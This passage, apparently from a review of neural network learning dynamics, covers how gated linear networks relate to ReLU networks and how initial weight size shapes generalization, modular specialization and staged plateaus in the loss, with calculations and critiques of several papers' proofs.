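The simulated networks also have no separate pathways to compete with the shared one. They have one hidden matrix, and domains fail to share only when they use different directions in the hidden layers. The relevant competitor is therefore a pattern in which only some domains share directions.

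The network's complete map can be pictured as a large table with one block for each route. At the start of training, growth follows the modes of a table that has the correct map in every trained block and zeros in every untrained one. For each mode of the basic task, the strongest pattern in this table treats all the domains alike, and learning it gives correct answers on every route. The next-strongest pattern, which competes with it, varies from domain to domain and helps on many trained routes but does harm on many untrained ones.

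The size of the runner-up depends on which routes training covers. Suppose that input 1 goes with outputs 1 to K, input 2 with outputs 2 to K + 1, and so on around a circle. For M = 10, its strength compared with the shared pattern is:

| Outputs per input, K | Routes trained | Strength of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 4 | 40% | 77% |
| 7 | 70% | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

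The runner-up stops growing once the network has learned the shared pattern, because no error is left on the trained routes. If the two start with the same total weights, the runner-up's weights have by then grown about fourfold at K = 4 and about twentyfold at K = 2. Strength is the product of three weights, so with starting weights of 0.05, the runner-up reaches a strength of about 0.01 at K = 4 and about 1 at K = 2. At K = 2 it is therefore as strong as the shared pattern, and the network gives wrong answers on untrained routes.

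This simple calculation ignores interference between the patterns, but it agrees with two features of the experiments. For routes arranged in this way, the runner-up depends almost entirely on the percentage of routes trained. At 40 per cent its relative strength is 77 per cent for M = 10 and 76 per cent for M = 100, which would put the threshold at about the same percentage in small and large networks. (If training covered a random selection of routes, the runner-up would weaken as M grows, and so would the need for broad coverage.)

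The threshold should also fall if the starting weights are smaller. With starting weights of 0.005, the runner-up reaches a strength of only about 0.001 even at K = 2. In separate MNIST experiments on the size of the starting weights, Saxe and colleagues trained each input with only 10 outputs, which is 10 per cent of the routes for M = 100 and 25 per cent for M = 40. They report that generalization to untrained routes still emerged when the starting weights were small. The 40 per cent figure is therefore best read as specific to the settings that produced it.

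### Filling in the missing blocks

Predicting the untrained blocks from the trained ones resembles matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a partly known table. A common approach is to choose the completion of lowest rank, the one with the fewest modes. In the routing task, repeating the same correct map in every block requires only the four modes of the basic task, fewer than a solution with unrelated maps for different domains.

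Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained products of two matrices on such tables. They call the known entries connected if you can get from any one to any other by moving between known entries in the same row or column. Starting from very small random weights, gradient descent consistently found a completion of the lowest possible rank when the entries were connected, but generally not when they were disconnected. In one example, a 4 by 4 table was missing a single entry, and its rank would be 3 only if that entry was 1.2. Small starting weights led to a solution of rank 3, while large ones almost always gave rank 4.

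If we apply the same idea to routing, K = 1 leaves each input-output pair disconnected from the others. With the circular arrangement, K = 2 connects all the domains, and repeating the correct map is then the only completion with four modes. This fits the calculation above, in which K = 2 is enough if the starting weights are small enough. At K = 1, the runner-up is as strong as the shared pattern whatever the size of the starting weights.

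The comparison isn't exact. Bai and colleagues used two matrices, so disconnected parts of the table trained independently, whereas the routing network still has a shared hidden matrix. Three matrices may help, since *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that the tendency toward low rank strengthens with depth.

### Large starting weights keep the domains separate

Saxe and colleagues repeated the routing simulation with a wide range of starting weights. The network reached zero training error in every case. With small weights, the error fell in stages and the network generalized to untrained routes. With large weights, the error fell quickly and smoothly, but the network didn't generalize to those routes. In the image experiments, the network also performed well on trained routes whatever the size of the starting weights, but generalized only when they were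 small.

The hidden activity shows why. The networks with small starting weights represented the canary the same way in every input domain, while those with large starting weights kept a separate random representation of it for each domain until the end of training.

In a wide hidden layer, the random representations from two input domains are almost at right angles, and so are the hidden directions that two output domains respond to. A small weight change that corrects one route therefore has almost no effect on any other, even if both pass through the same hidden matrix. The network can correct all its trained routes by changing each weight slightly, while the untrained routes roughly keep their initial random outputs.

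Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied more generally how lazily trained models handle new combinations. Their models have fixed features, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Such a model can fit any training data, but its output on a new combination must be a sum of values for the components, and groups of components, that appeared in training. For example, it can learn to add two familiar numbers in a new pairing, but it cannot infer that A belongs with C after learning that A belongs with B and B with C.

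The theorem does not rule out routing in such models, because the correct properties depend only on the item, and the item is familiar. The failure is closer to a second problem that Lippl and Stachenfeld identified, which they call memorization leak. Even when a model learns the right rule, part of each correct answer in training comes from the exact combination presented, and that part is missing for a new combination. In a wide routing network with large starting weights, nearly the whole answer depends on the exact route.

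### When modules fail to specialize

The race favours what the routes have in common, which is the correct solution in the routing task. But sharing can be harmful when two parts of a task need different hidden features. Engineers often divide a network into modules, hoping each will specialize in one part of the task. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) used linear networks to work out when this succeeds.

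In the simplest example, the network receives information about eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. Each feature has two possible values, so three numbers describe an object. The network also has a separate input unit for each object, which serves as the object's name. Some of the outputs it must produce depend only on the features, and others are unique to each object. A network that used only the features to produce the first kind could do so correctly for all eight objects after training on a few. Three randomly chosen objects would be enough 57 per cent of the time, and four about 91 per cent.

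Jarvis and colleagues solved the learning curves for a family of such datasets. They proved that an undivided network never learns to base the feature outputs on the features alone, because one mode always mixes the features with the names. A separate module for the feature outputs doesn't solve the problem if it still receives the names. Only a complete division, with features connected to feature outputs and names to name outputs, gives the intended solution.

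Suppose we train a linear network on four of the eight objects, chosen so that the three features are uncorrelated, and give each name unit the value 2. The network then draws half of every feature output from the features and half from the name. For a new object, the name unit has no trained weights, so the output is half the correct size. If the name units have the value 1 instead, the output is 80 per cent of the correct size.

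An output of half the correct size still has the correct sign, which may be enough in a task that requires choosing between left and right. Jarvis and colleagues use a strict definition, under which any contribution from the names counts as a failure. Their theorem therefore does not imply that undivided networks always choose wrongly on new objects.

Another test of the idea used images of three handwritten digits side by side. A convolutional network with ReLU units had 30 outputs for identifying each digit separately and 1,000 outputs for identifying the whole number, from 0 to 999. When both sets of outputs shared all the hidden layers, the error on the separate digits could not finish falling until the error on the whole numbers was low. When each set had its own convolutional layers, with half the filters each, the digit outputs reached almost zero error on new images. The whole-number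 outputs generalized poorly in both networks.

Sharing a hidden matrix made generalization possible in the routing task, where all the outputs need the same information about the item. In the digit task, the 1,000 whole-number outputs instead favour hidden features for particular combinations of digits, which are of little use for recognizing a single digit in a new combination. Pathway counting predicts that weights shared by many routes grow quickly, but not whether the learned features will be useful on new examples.

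Dividing the network correctly also requires knowing the task's structure in advance. Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could find the right division by itself. In the routing task, the experimenters supplied the division through the gates.

Partly separating a network into modules may do little to make them specialize. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained two small recurrent modules, each of which saw a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, so ideally the modules needed to exchange only one bit of information. Even with about a tenth of the possible connections between them, the modules specialized only weakly. Strong specialization required almost complete separation, and was more common when the modules had few units and when the two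 digits were not strongly correlated.

Starting weights affect specialization as well as sharing. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* reports an experiment with variational autoencoders, networks that compress images into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. When the networks started from smaller weights, each number was more likely to represent a single property of the image, although the quality of the reconstructions hardly changed. As in the routing task, networks with about the same training error had differently organized hidden layers.

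## A ReLU network matched by a gated linear network

Someone had to choose the gates in the gated networks described so far. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) instead started with ordinary ReLU networks and looked for the gates that would make a gated linear network train in the same way. They then used the gated network's equations to explain what the ReLU network learned and how quickly.

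### Copying a network unit by unit

Every ReLU network has an equivalent gated linear network, because a ReLU unit is a linear unit whose gate is open when its input is positive. With the same weights and matching gates, the two networks produce the same outputs. They also have the same gradients, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. Their weights therefore follow the same path during training, as long as each gate is updated whenever the matching ReLU unit switches on or off.

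This copy does not by itself help explain the ReLU network, because it has as many gates as the ReLU network has hidden units, and finding their values requires training the ReLU network first. The copy becomes informative when many units have the same on-off pattern, because units that are on for exactly the same examples form one pathway. A network with hundreds of hidden units but only four patterns therefore has four pathways, and the equations for gated networks give a learning curve for each.

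Jarvis and colleagues call a gated linear network a rectified linear network if it produces the same output as a particular ReLU network on every example throughout training. They aim to find one with as few gating patterns as possible.

It also helps if the patterns stay fixed. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) states that, for ReLU networks of any depth, the comparison with a linear network holds on the training examples as long as no unit switches on or off for any of them. In the two tasks below, fixed gates are enough for all of training in networks with one hidden layer.

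### Exclusive-or with a linear way out

The first task adds a third number to the inputs of exclusive-or. It equals Δ when the target is 1 and −Δ when the target is −1:

| First bit | Second bit | Third number | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |

At Δ = 0 the task is exclusive-or, which no linear network can solve. For any Δ above 0, a linear network can separate the two classes using only the third number, which differs by 2Δ between them.

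Jarvis and colleagues compared two gating schemes. The linear scheme has one pathway that is open on the two positive examples and another that is open on the two negative ones. Averaging target times input over all four examples gives the positive pathway the correlation matrix (0, 0, Δ/2), because the bits of its two examples cancel. Its mode strength is therefore

s = Δ/2

and its input variance is d = Δ²/2. The negative pathway has the same values.

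The exclusive-or scheme has four pathways, each open on one example. For the first example the correlation matrix is ¼ (1, −1, Δ), so

s = ¼ √(2 + Δ²)

and d = (2 + Δ²)/4. Each pathway is open only half as often as in the linear scheme, but the bits no longer cancel and add to its strength. (The paper prints a variance four times smaller for this scheme, which would make the loss end below zero. The mistake does not affect the strengths.)

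In both schemes the pathways never overlap, so each follows the usual sigmoid. Starting from a strength of 0.001, they reach an output of half the correct size at these times:

| Δ | s, linear scheme | s, exclusive-or scheme | Half learned, linear | Half learned, exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | Never | 9.3τ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 15.2τ | 8.7τ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 6.9τ | 7.3τ |
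| 2 | 1 | 0.612 | 3.1τ | 4.9τ |

The strengths are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The exclusive-or scheme is faster below this value, and the linear scheme is faster above it. The crossover is approximate because learning time also depends slightly on the strength each pathway must reach. With a starting strength of 0.001, the halfway times are equal at a Δ of about 0.92, and this value moves toward 0.82 as the starting weights shrink.

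To test this, Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, starting from very small random weights, for a range of Δ values. The loss curves matched those of whichever gated network learned faster, on both sides of the crossover.

For Δ below about 1.41, the race can take place inside a single network. A unit whose input weights point along the third direction is active for both positive examples, while one that points at a single positive example is active only for that example. The gradient keeps both kinds of unit that way. Small random initial weights produce both kinds, and the kind that grows faster fits the data before the other has grown much.

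Between Δ = 0 and the crossover, the ReLU network therefore learns a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would separate the classes. This changes its output on some new inputs. For example, when Δ = 0.5, the input (1, 1, 0.5) has the bits of a negative example but the third number of the positive ones. The linear solution outputs 1 for this input, while the exclusive-or solution, in which every hidden unit points at its own example, outputs about −0.56.

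The network learns a nonlinear function here, even though a linear one would also fit the data, because the nonlinear one has the stronger correlations. This conflicts with the common claim that neural networks learn the simplest function that fits their data.

### The same items in three contexts

The second task is closer to the table of canaries and roses. The network receives one of eight items and one of three contexts, each as a one-hot input, so there are 24 examples. One block of outputs lists properties that an item has in every context. Each of three other blocks lists properties that apply in only one context (A, B or C), and its correct output is zero in the other two.

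A linear network cannot solve this task because it can use the context only to add a constant to each output, as in the earlier task with two contexts. It therefore cannot learn a property that separates the canary from the salmon in one context but not in the others.

Jarvis and colleagues used a gated linear network with four pathways to match a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The common pathway is always open, receives the item and the context, and learns as much of the task as a linear network can. Each of the other three is open in two of the three contexts, receives only the item, and corrects the common pathway's errors. All four connect to every output.

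A smaller version shows how the corrections add up. Suppose that there are only four items, that the canary alone can fly, and that "flies" counts only in context A. If the common pathway finishes learning first, the contributions to the output "flies" for the canary are:

| Pathway | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Open in A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | Closed |
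| Open in A and C | 0.25 | Closed | 0.25 |
| Open in B and C | Closed | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No pathway produces the correct output by itself. The pathway for A and B raises the output in context B, where it should be zero, and the pathway for B and C lowers it again. Without the pathway for B and C, the network would give "flies" a value of 0.5 in contexts B and C.

The gated network's loss closely followed the ReLU network's, and their outputs agreed at the points in training that Jarvis and colleagues sampled. They also used multidimensional scaling to compare the hidden layers. This method produces a map where examples with similar hidden activity lie close together. The two networks' maps were nearly identical throughout training. Comparing hidden layers is a stronger test than comparing losses, because networks with the same loss can organise their hidden layers quite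 differently.

### No unit for a single context

The matching gated network has no module devoted to a single context, though an engineer would probably build one for each. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the trained ReLU network also has no hidden units devoted to a single context. Each of its hidden units is active in either two or all three contexts.

Neuroscientists call a neuron's response to a combination of variables mixed selectivity. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex during a complex task. Jarvis and colleagues propose that mixed selectivity may arise because units that serve several contexts reduce the error sooner than units that serve one.

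The comparison with the brain has limits. The review describes populations without separate cell types, where the mixture of variables changes continuously across neurons. But the units in the ReLU network fall into four distinct types, which is why Jarvis and colleagues call the units' mixed selectivity "structured".

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) offers another explanation, deriving mixed selectivity from energy efficiency. Neurons should sometimes mix two variables because doing so requires less activity, even if the task requires no nonlinear combination of them. Learning speed and energy efficiency could both contribute, and their effects would be hard to separate in a fully trained animal. But the learning-speed account predicts an order of events, which recordings made during learning could test.

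### Which gates a ReLU unit can have

Other sets of gates could match the same loss curve equally well, so Jarvis and colleagues tried to prove that their four pathways are the only solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the hidden units.

A ReLU unit uses the same weights to decide whether it is on and to compute its activity, so its gate cannot follow just any on-off pattern. Lemma 4.1 states that on this task, every pattern a trained network with one hidden layer can use either depends only on the context or turns the unit on for a single example.

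The proof takes two items and two contexts. Let a unit have weights a and b from the items and c and d from the contexts. Suppose that it is on for item 2 in context 1 and for item 1 in context 2, and off for the other two examples. Then

b + c > 0 and a + d > 0

a + c ≤ 0 and b + d ≤ 0

Adding the inequalities in the first line gives a + b + c + d > 0, and adding those in the second gives a + b + c + d ≤ 0, so no single unit can produce the exclusive-or pattern.

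This proof does not fully establish the lemma. With the weights a = 1, b = −1, c = 2 and d = 0, a unit is on for three of the four examples and off for item 2 in context 2. The proof omits this pattern, which depends on both the item and the context.

The proof also rules out gates that depend only on the item, wrongly assuming that such a pathway could not produce different answers in different contexts. A pathway open only for the canary can still receive the context as an input, and because the contexts are one-hot, a linear map can give a different answer for each. One pathway per item would therefore solve the task. These pathways may well lose the race, but the lemma doesn't show this.

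### The argument for a single winner

According to Proposition 4.2, exactly one set of gates reproduces the ReLU network's loss, and a gated network with any other set learns more slowly. Jarvis and colleagues argue for this by elimination.

One step compares pathways that use every input and output with pathways that leave some out. It relies on an interlacing theorem, by which deleting rows or columns from a matrix never increases its kth largest singular value, for any k. In the four-item task, for example, deleting the row "grows" lowers the largest strength from 2.65 to 1.73. A pathway that ignores some properties or input units therefore has no mode stronger than the corresponding mode of a pathway that uses them all.

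Another step compares pathways that are open on different numbers of examples. All inputs and targets in this task are zero or positive, so adding examples cannot reduce any entry of a pathway's input-output correlation matrix, and therefore cannot reduce the matrix's largest singular value. The common pathway is open on every example and connects to everything, so it has the strongest leading mode.

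Once the common pathway has finished learning, the context units no longer correlate with the remaining error, so a pathway for a single item can only learn through that item's input unit. Jarvis and colleagues treat this as deleting all the other items and apply the interlacing theorem again.

That leaves pathways open in one context and pathways open in two. The choice between them rests on simulation rather than proof. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both schemes, and the pathways open in two contexts learned faster and matched the ReLU network. When they trained all six pathways together, the three open in only one context stayed inactive.

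The result is therefore partly a theorem and partly a numerical finding about one dataset. The interlacing theorem shows that a smaller pathway is no faster, but not that it is strictly slower. The argument about adding examples covers only the leading mode, while the loss depends on all of them. These limits and the gaps in the lemma leave the uniqueness claim unproved as stated. The claim that these four pathways describe this network well is much better supported, because the two networks match in loss, outputs and hidden layers.

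### Why the pathways skip only one context

Comparing strengths would predict a tie in the simulated step. Let s be the strength in the property table of a pattern across items, such as animals against plants, and suppose that all the blocks of properties use the same table. After the common pathway has learned its share, the pattern's remaining strength is 0.82s both for a pathway open in one context and for a pathway open in two.

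The tie is probably broken earlier, while the common pathway is still learning. At that stage, the properties that hold in every context are still part of the error, and they drive a pathway harder if it is open in more contexts. Summed over examples, the strength is 1.41s for a pathway open in one context, 2.45s for one open in two and 3.46s for the common pathway. By the time the common pathway has learned the pattern, the two-context pathways have gone through 71 per cent of the doublings they need and the one-context pathways through 41 per cent. The two-context pathways then need about half as long to finish as the one-context pathways. The reasoning is the same as for two inputs that merge late.

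This rough calculation assumes aligned weights and tiny starting values. It can be checked against another result, because Jarvis and colleagues also trained networks with four and five contexts. With C contexts, the matching gated network had a common pathway and C other pathways, each open in C − 1 contexts. For four contexts the calculation gives:

| Contexts in which the pathway is open | Strength at the start | Strength after the common pathway | Time still needed |
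|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41s | 0.87s | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.45s | s | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.46s | 0.87s | 0.26 |

(The times are in units of (τ/s) ln(1/a₀), where a₀ is the size of the starting weights.)

The pathways open in three contexts finish learning first, as in the trained networks, because they have an early lead. Without that lead, the strengths that remain after the common pathway is learned would favour the pathways open in two contexts.

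When every context has the same hierarchy of properties, the context pathways are all equally strong and have an exact solution. Any two of them are open together in C − 2 contexts, and their output patterns point partly in opposite directions, so each creates some error for the other to remove. With a strength of s and an input variance of d in its own dataset, each pathway follows

τ du/dt = 2u [ s − du/(C − 1) ]

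This is the familiar sigmoid, except that it levels off at (C − 1)s/d instead of s/d. Every pathway has to grow C − 1 times as strong as it would alone, because the others partly cancel it. The simulated networks followed these curves closely for three, four and five contexts. (The paper's appendix gives the wrong angles between the pathways' output patterns for four and five contexts, but its final differential equations are correct.)

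Adding contexts makes the units less specialized. With five contexts, a unit outside the common pathway is on in four of them. It is an open question whether this continues with hundreds of contexts, or with contexts that have little in common. In these experiments, all the contexts apply to the same items, and a large block of properties is the same in each.

### A second hidden layer

With two hidden layers, the second layer receives combinations of items and contexts from the first, so its gates can have patterns that Lemma 4.1 excludes for a single unit receiving the raw inputs.

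The ReLU network used little of this freedom. Jarvis and colleagues found that all the units in its first hidden layer were active for every example, which makes that layer linear. The second layer again had a common pathway and three pathways that were each open in two contexts.

Jarvis and colleagues trained the ReLU network and the gated network 100 times each. With one hidden layer, different random starts had given practically the same loss curve, but with two, the loss dropped at different times in different runs because the weights took varying amounts of time to line up with the modes of the data. The common pathway lined up after around 500 passes through the data, and the context pathways only appeared after around 12,000. In some runs, the context pathways did not settle on a consistent set of modes early in training, which violates an assumption of the theory.

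Jarvis and colleagues therefore had to compare typical runs. For each kind of network, they picked the run closest to the average loss curve, and these two runs agreed closely. The spread of the 100 curves was also similar, and the two networks produced the same outputs during plateaus. In their conference presentation, they call the deeper network's training "inconsistent" and say that the gated network fits the distribution of the deeper network's learning curves.

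This result is weaker than the one for one hidden layer, because the gated network predicts the stages, their order and the output at each, but not when a particular ReLU network will reach them. As in single chains, the length of the plateau is much more sensitive to the starting weights with three matrices than with two, so a small difference in the random starting weights can shift the curve a long way.

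### Finding the gates by clustering

For these tasks, Jarvis and colleagues could guess plausible gates and check them. They also tested a method, which they call preliminary, for extracting the gates directly from a ReLU network.

The procedure trains the ReLU network several times. Every 100 passes through the data, it records which of the 24 examples each hidden unit is on for, as a row of ones and zeros. It then groups the rows from all units, times and runs using k-means, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters with similar members. The average row of each cluster becomes the gating pattern of one pathway. Sampling during training helps detect the common pathway, which emerges early.

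On the three-context task, four clusters gave exactly the gates that Jarvis and colleagues had found by hand. With three clusters, one average row blended the common pathway with a context pathway and contained values between 0 and 1, a sign of too few clusters. To choose the number of clusters, Jarvis and colleagues built a gated network for each candidate number and measured how much its behaviour differed from the ReLU network's. The difference shrank little beyond four clusters.

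The method assumes that each unit keeps the same pattern for most of training, and it requires the number of patterns to be small. If a network has thousands, the clusters will be as hard to interpret as the original units. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the whole approach.

### Predicting the gates before training

Clustering describes a network after it has been trained. Ideally, a theory of learning would predict which pathways will emerge before training starts. The neural race suggests doing this by listing the possible gating schemes, calculating how fast each one learns, and picking the fastest. The crossover at 0.82 is a prediction of this kind, since the calculation needs only the data and the two candidate schemes.

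The difficulty is in drawing up the list. In the exclusive-or task with a third number, one obvious candidate is a single pathway that is always open. Its strength is Δ, twice that of the linear scheme, so it would beat the exclusive-or scheme at any Δ above about 0.37. That prediction would be wrong, because no unit in this network can be on for all four examples. The four inputs add up to zero, and so do a unit's responses to them before the ReLU, which means that they cannot all be positive. (A unit with an adjustable constant added to its input could be on for all four.)

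Leaving out a scheme that ReLU units can use would be just as misleading. With 24 examples, a single unit has about 17 million possible on-off patterns, and a scheme combines several of them. Lemma 4.1 was meant to reduce the list to a handful, but its proof left out some patterns even for this small, symmetric task.

The 2022 neural race paper noted that its analysis of exclusive-or gave no way to select the gates. *Make Haste Slowly* provides a rule for choosing between gating schemes once someone has listed them, along with good evidence that ReLU networks follow it on two small tasks. For a new task, the list still has to come from insight into the data or from an already trained network.

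## Nonlinear networks whose gates are not given in advance

The exact solutions for gated linear networks assume fixed gates, but in an ordinary ReLU network any training step can switch a unit on or off for some examples. Experiments on ReLU networks still show plateaus and drops in the loss, and several theorems explain parts of this pattern. Most cover only the first drop, and the few that cover a whole sequence apply only to special networks or special training procedures.

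### Targets that networks learn in steps

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) traced the stages to the structure of the target. Their simplest setting has d input bits, each +1 or −1, and a target that depends on only a few of them. Any such target is a sum of products of bits. (Exclusive-or, for example, is the product of two bits with its sign reversed.) Suppose we add the products one at a time, in the order that brings in new bits most gradually. The target's leap is the largest number of new bits added in any one step.

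They conjectured that the leap determines how long stochastic gradient descent takes when every step uses a new example. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of steps is d^(leap − 1), or d if the leap is 1:

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The first and third targets depend on the same four bits. But with a small random start, the gradient's correlation with a product of four bits is only about d^(−3/2) for d bits, or 0.001 when d = 100, while its correlation with a single bit is of order 1. Once the network responds to z₁, the product z₁z₂ contains only one bit it doesn't yet respond to, so z₂ becomes easy to find, and then z₃ and z₄.

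In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units and 100 input bits learned a sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. It learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and a network with one hidden layer, smooth hidden units and a single output. The proof covers the whole sequence of stages only when the leaps get larger from one stage to the next. It also assumes a procedure that, unlike ordinary training, trains the two layers one after the other and projects the weights back into a limited range.

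### Wide networks that act like narrow ones

In the paper on saddle-to-saddle dynamics mentioned at the start, Zhang and colleagues derived stages from the architecture instead. They consider a layer that sums the contributions of many interchangeable units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image) or attention heads.

If a network with one hidden unit has trained until its error stops falling, adding a second unit with all its weights at zero does not change the output. The new unit has zero activity, so its output weights have zero gradient. Those output weights are also zero, so no error signal reaches the unit's input weights. The best one-unit solution is therefore also a point of zero gradient in the two-unit network, and under mild conditions it is a saddle. By the same construction, the best two-unit solution is a point of zero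 gradient in the three-unit network, and so on.

The wider network can also train exactly like a narrower one. Suppose one ReLU unit has input weights u and output weights v, and another has 2u and 2v. Both are active on the same examples, and the second's activation is always twice the first's. Its output weights therefore change twice as fast. Its input weights do too, because the error reaches them through output weights twice as large. The second unit's weights thus stay twice the first's throughout training, and together the two units contribute what a single unit with input weights u and output weights 5v would.

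A set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is on it is called an invariant manifold. Which manifolds exist depends on the kind of unit:

| Network | Units that act as fewer units | What each new stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Some are weighted sums of others | One to the rank |
| ReLU | Some are positive multiples of others | A kink |
| Linear or ReLU convolutional | The same relations, between kernels | A kernel |
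| Units that square their input | Some have zero weights | A unit |

(A kink is a place where the output changes slope. ReLU units with proportional weights all switch on at the same place, so together they produce only one.)

In each stage of training, the network leaves a saddle for a neighbouring manifold with one more effective unit and follows it to the best solution that this number of units allows. If that solution still has some error, it is usually the next saddle.

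Both constructions work at any depth, with any number of outputs and for any loss that is smooth in the output. They show that a staircase route exists, but not whether training takes it. Zhang and colleagues analysed that question only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Two reasons for a plateau

In a linear network, the stages are separate because some modes grow faster than others. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the weights start at a small random size ε, then by the time the strongest mode's weights reach order 1, the rest have only reached about

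ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. In the four-item task, with strengths of 2.65 and 1.73, this is about 0.09 for ε = 0.001 and 0.008 for ε = 0.000001. The weights of all the hidden units are then nearly multiples of a single pattern, so the network is close to the manifold with one effective unit. This theorem allows many outputs but covers only the first stage. Near a later saddle the equations have the same form, with the learned modes removed, and the argument repeats informally.

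Squaring units separate for a different reason. Such a unit contributes v(u·x)² to the output, so its growth near zero resembles dv/dt = v². Two units that start at 0.010 and 0.009 follow

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

When the first reaches 1, at time 99, the second is at only 0.083. If both start ten times smaller, the second is at 0.009 when the first reaches 1. The same rule governed two very deep pathways, where a small lead also decided the outcome. The corresponding result for squaring networks applies to networks with one output and again covers only the first stage.

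In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the data and in the number of units. When all the mode strengths were equal, the linear network kept its first plateau but then learned every mode together. An attention network, whose units behave like squaring units near zero, still had plateaus, though shorter ones, because its units started at different sizes. Adding units barely changed the linear network's curve but shortened the attention network's plateaus, because the largest starting sizes are closer together when there are more random starts.

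The trained weights also differ. In the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues note that stages caused by the data produce low-rank weights, while stages caused by the starting weights produce sparse ones. A low-rank network spreads each feature over many units, whereas a sparse network uses only a few units and the rest can be removed.

Learning can happen in stages even when the weights don't start near zero. In linear networks that started from large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance, the error fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus and drops. When the starting rank equalled the rank the task needed, the error fell smoothly throughout, although the final weights still had low rank. A smooth error curve is therefore weaker evidence of lazy training than people often assume.

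### Digits and a tanh network

In a small test on real images in the same paper, linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to tell two handwritten digits apart, for four pairs of digits. Both kinds showed two plateaus, and the rank of the first layer rose by about one at each drop. The second plateau was longest for 3 and 5, the most similar pair. The strength that governs that plateau in the linear network is 1.38 for 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1.

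For ReLU networks, this agreement is evidence but not proof. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that directions in the data separate the stages in ReLU networks, as they do in linear networks. They base this on earlier studies, which found that ReLU units first turn toward the direction whose activity correlates best with the target. The units in the exclusive-or networks did this when they settled near single examples.

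Tanh networks probably do not follow the staircase in general. Small weights first grow into a rank-one pattern, as in a linear network. But tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), so if two tanh units have proportional weights, those weights don't stay proportional once the units leave the linear range. As a result, no manifold leads the network to the one-unit saddle. In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, the theory predicted the first drop but could not predict what followed. The earlier tanh simulation with 32 items did not test this, because its task was linear.

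Even for linear networks, it is hard to prove the order in which training approaches the later saddles. With ten modes, there are 45 saddles at which the network fits exactly two modes, and a proof must establish which of these training approaches. No general answer is known when the inputs are correlated.

### Dormant units and active units

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that predicts the time and size of each drop in the staircase. The algorithm applies to networks with one hidden layer, any number of outputs, and hidden units whose activity is zero when their input is zero.

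The algorithm sorts the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output, and active ones. It then alternates between two phases:

1. Each dormant unit turns toward the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, and grows. The other dormant units don't affect it, because none of them changes the error yet. The phase ends when the first unit's weights reach length 1, and that unit becomes active.
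2. The active units train together until the error stops falling. This produces the drop, and it also changes the remaining error that the dormant units respond to. (An active unit can shrink and become dormant again.)

The correlation between a unit's output and the remaining error, with the unit's weights scaled to length 1, is its utility. Let κ be the number of small weights that multiply each other in one unit. It is 2 for linear, ReLU and tanh units, which have one input weight and one output weight in each product, and 3 for squaring units. A unit whose weights start at length a₀ becomes active when κ times its utility, added up over time, reaches

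ln(1/a₀) for κ = 2

(a₀^(−(κ−2)) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ = 3 or more

These are the same two laws that hold for plateaus in linear chains, with κ in place of the number of matrices. So a squaring network with one hidden layer has plateaus as long as those of a linear chain with three matrices.

For the late-merging network with two inputs, each a single number with its own hidden unit, the algorithm gives the same ratio of learning times as the earlier formula.

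This network is the smallest interesting case of a diagonal linear network, which has one output and a separate pair of weights for each input. In diagonal linear networks, as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow provably passes through exactly the saddles that Kunin and colleagues' algorithm predicts, at the predicted times. Pesme and Flammarion had already worked out the whole sequence of saddles for gradient flow in 2023, and Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm gives the same sequence.

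For other networks, convergence remains unproven, and the support comes from comparing predicted curves with simulations. The most informative application is to networks with squaring units that learn modular addition (adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number). The algorithm predicts that these networks learn Fourier features (waves of different frequencies) one after another, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Earlier studies found such waves in trained networks but did not explain the order in which they appear.

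### How a deep ReLU network leaves the origin

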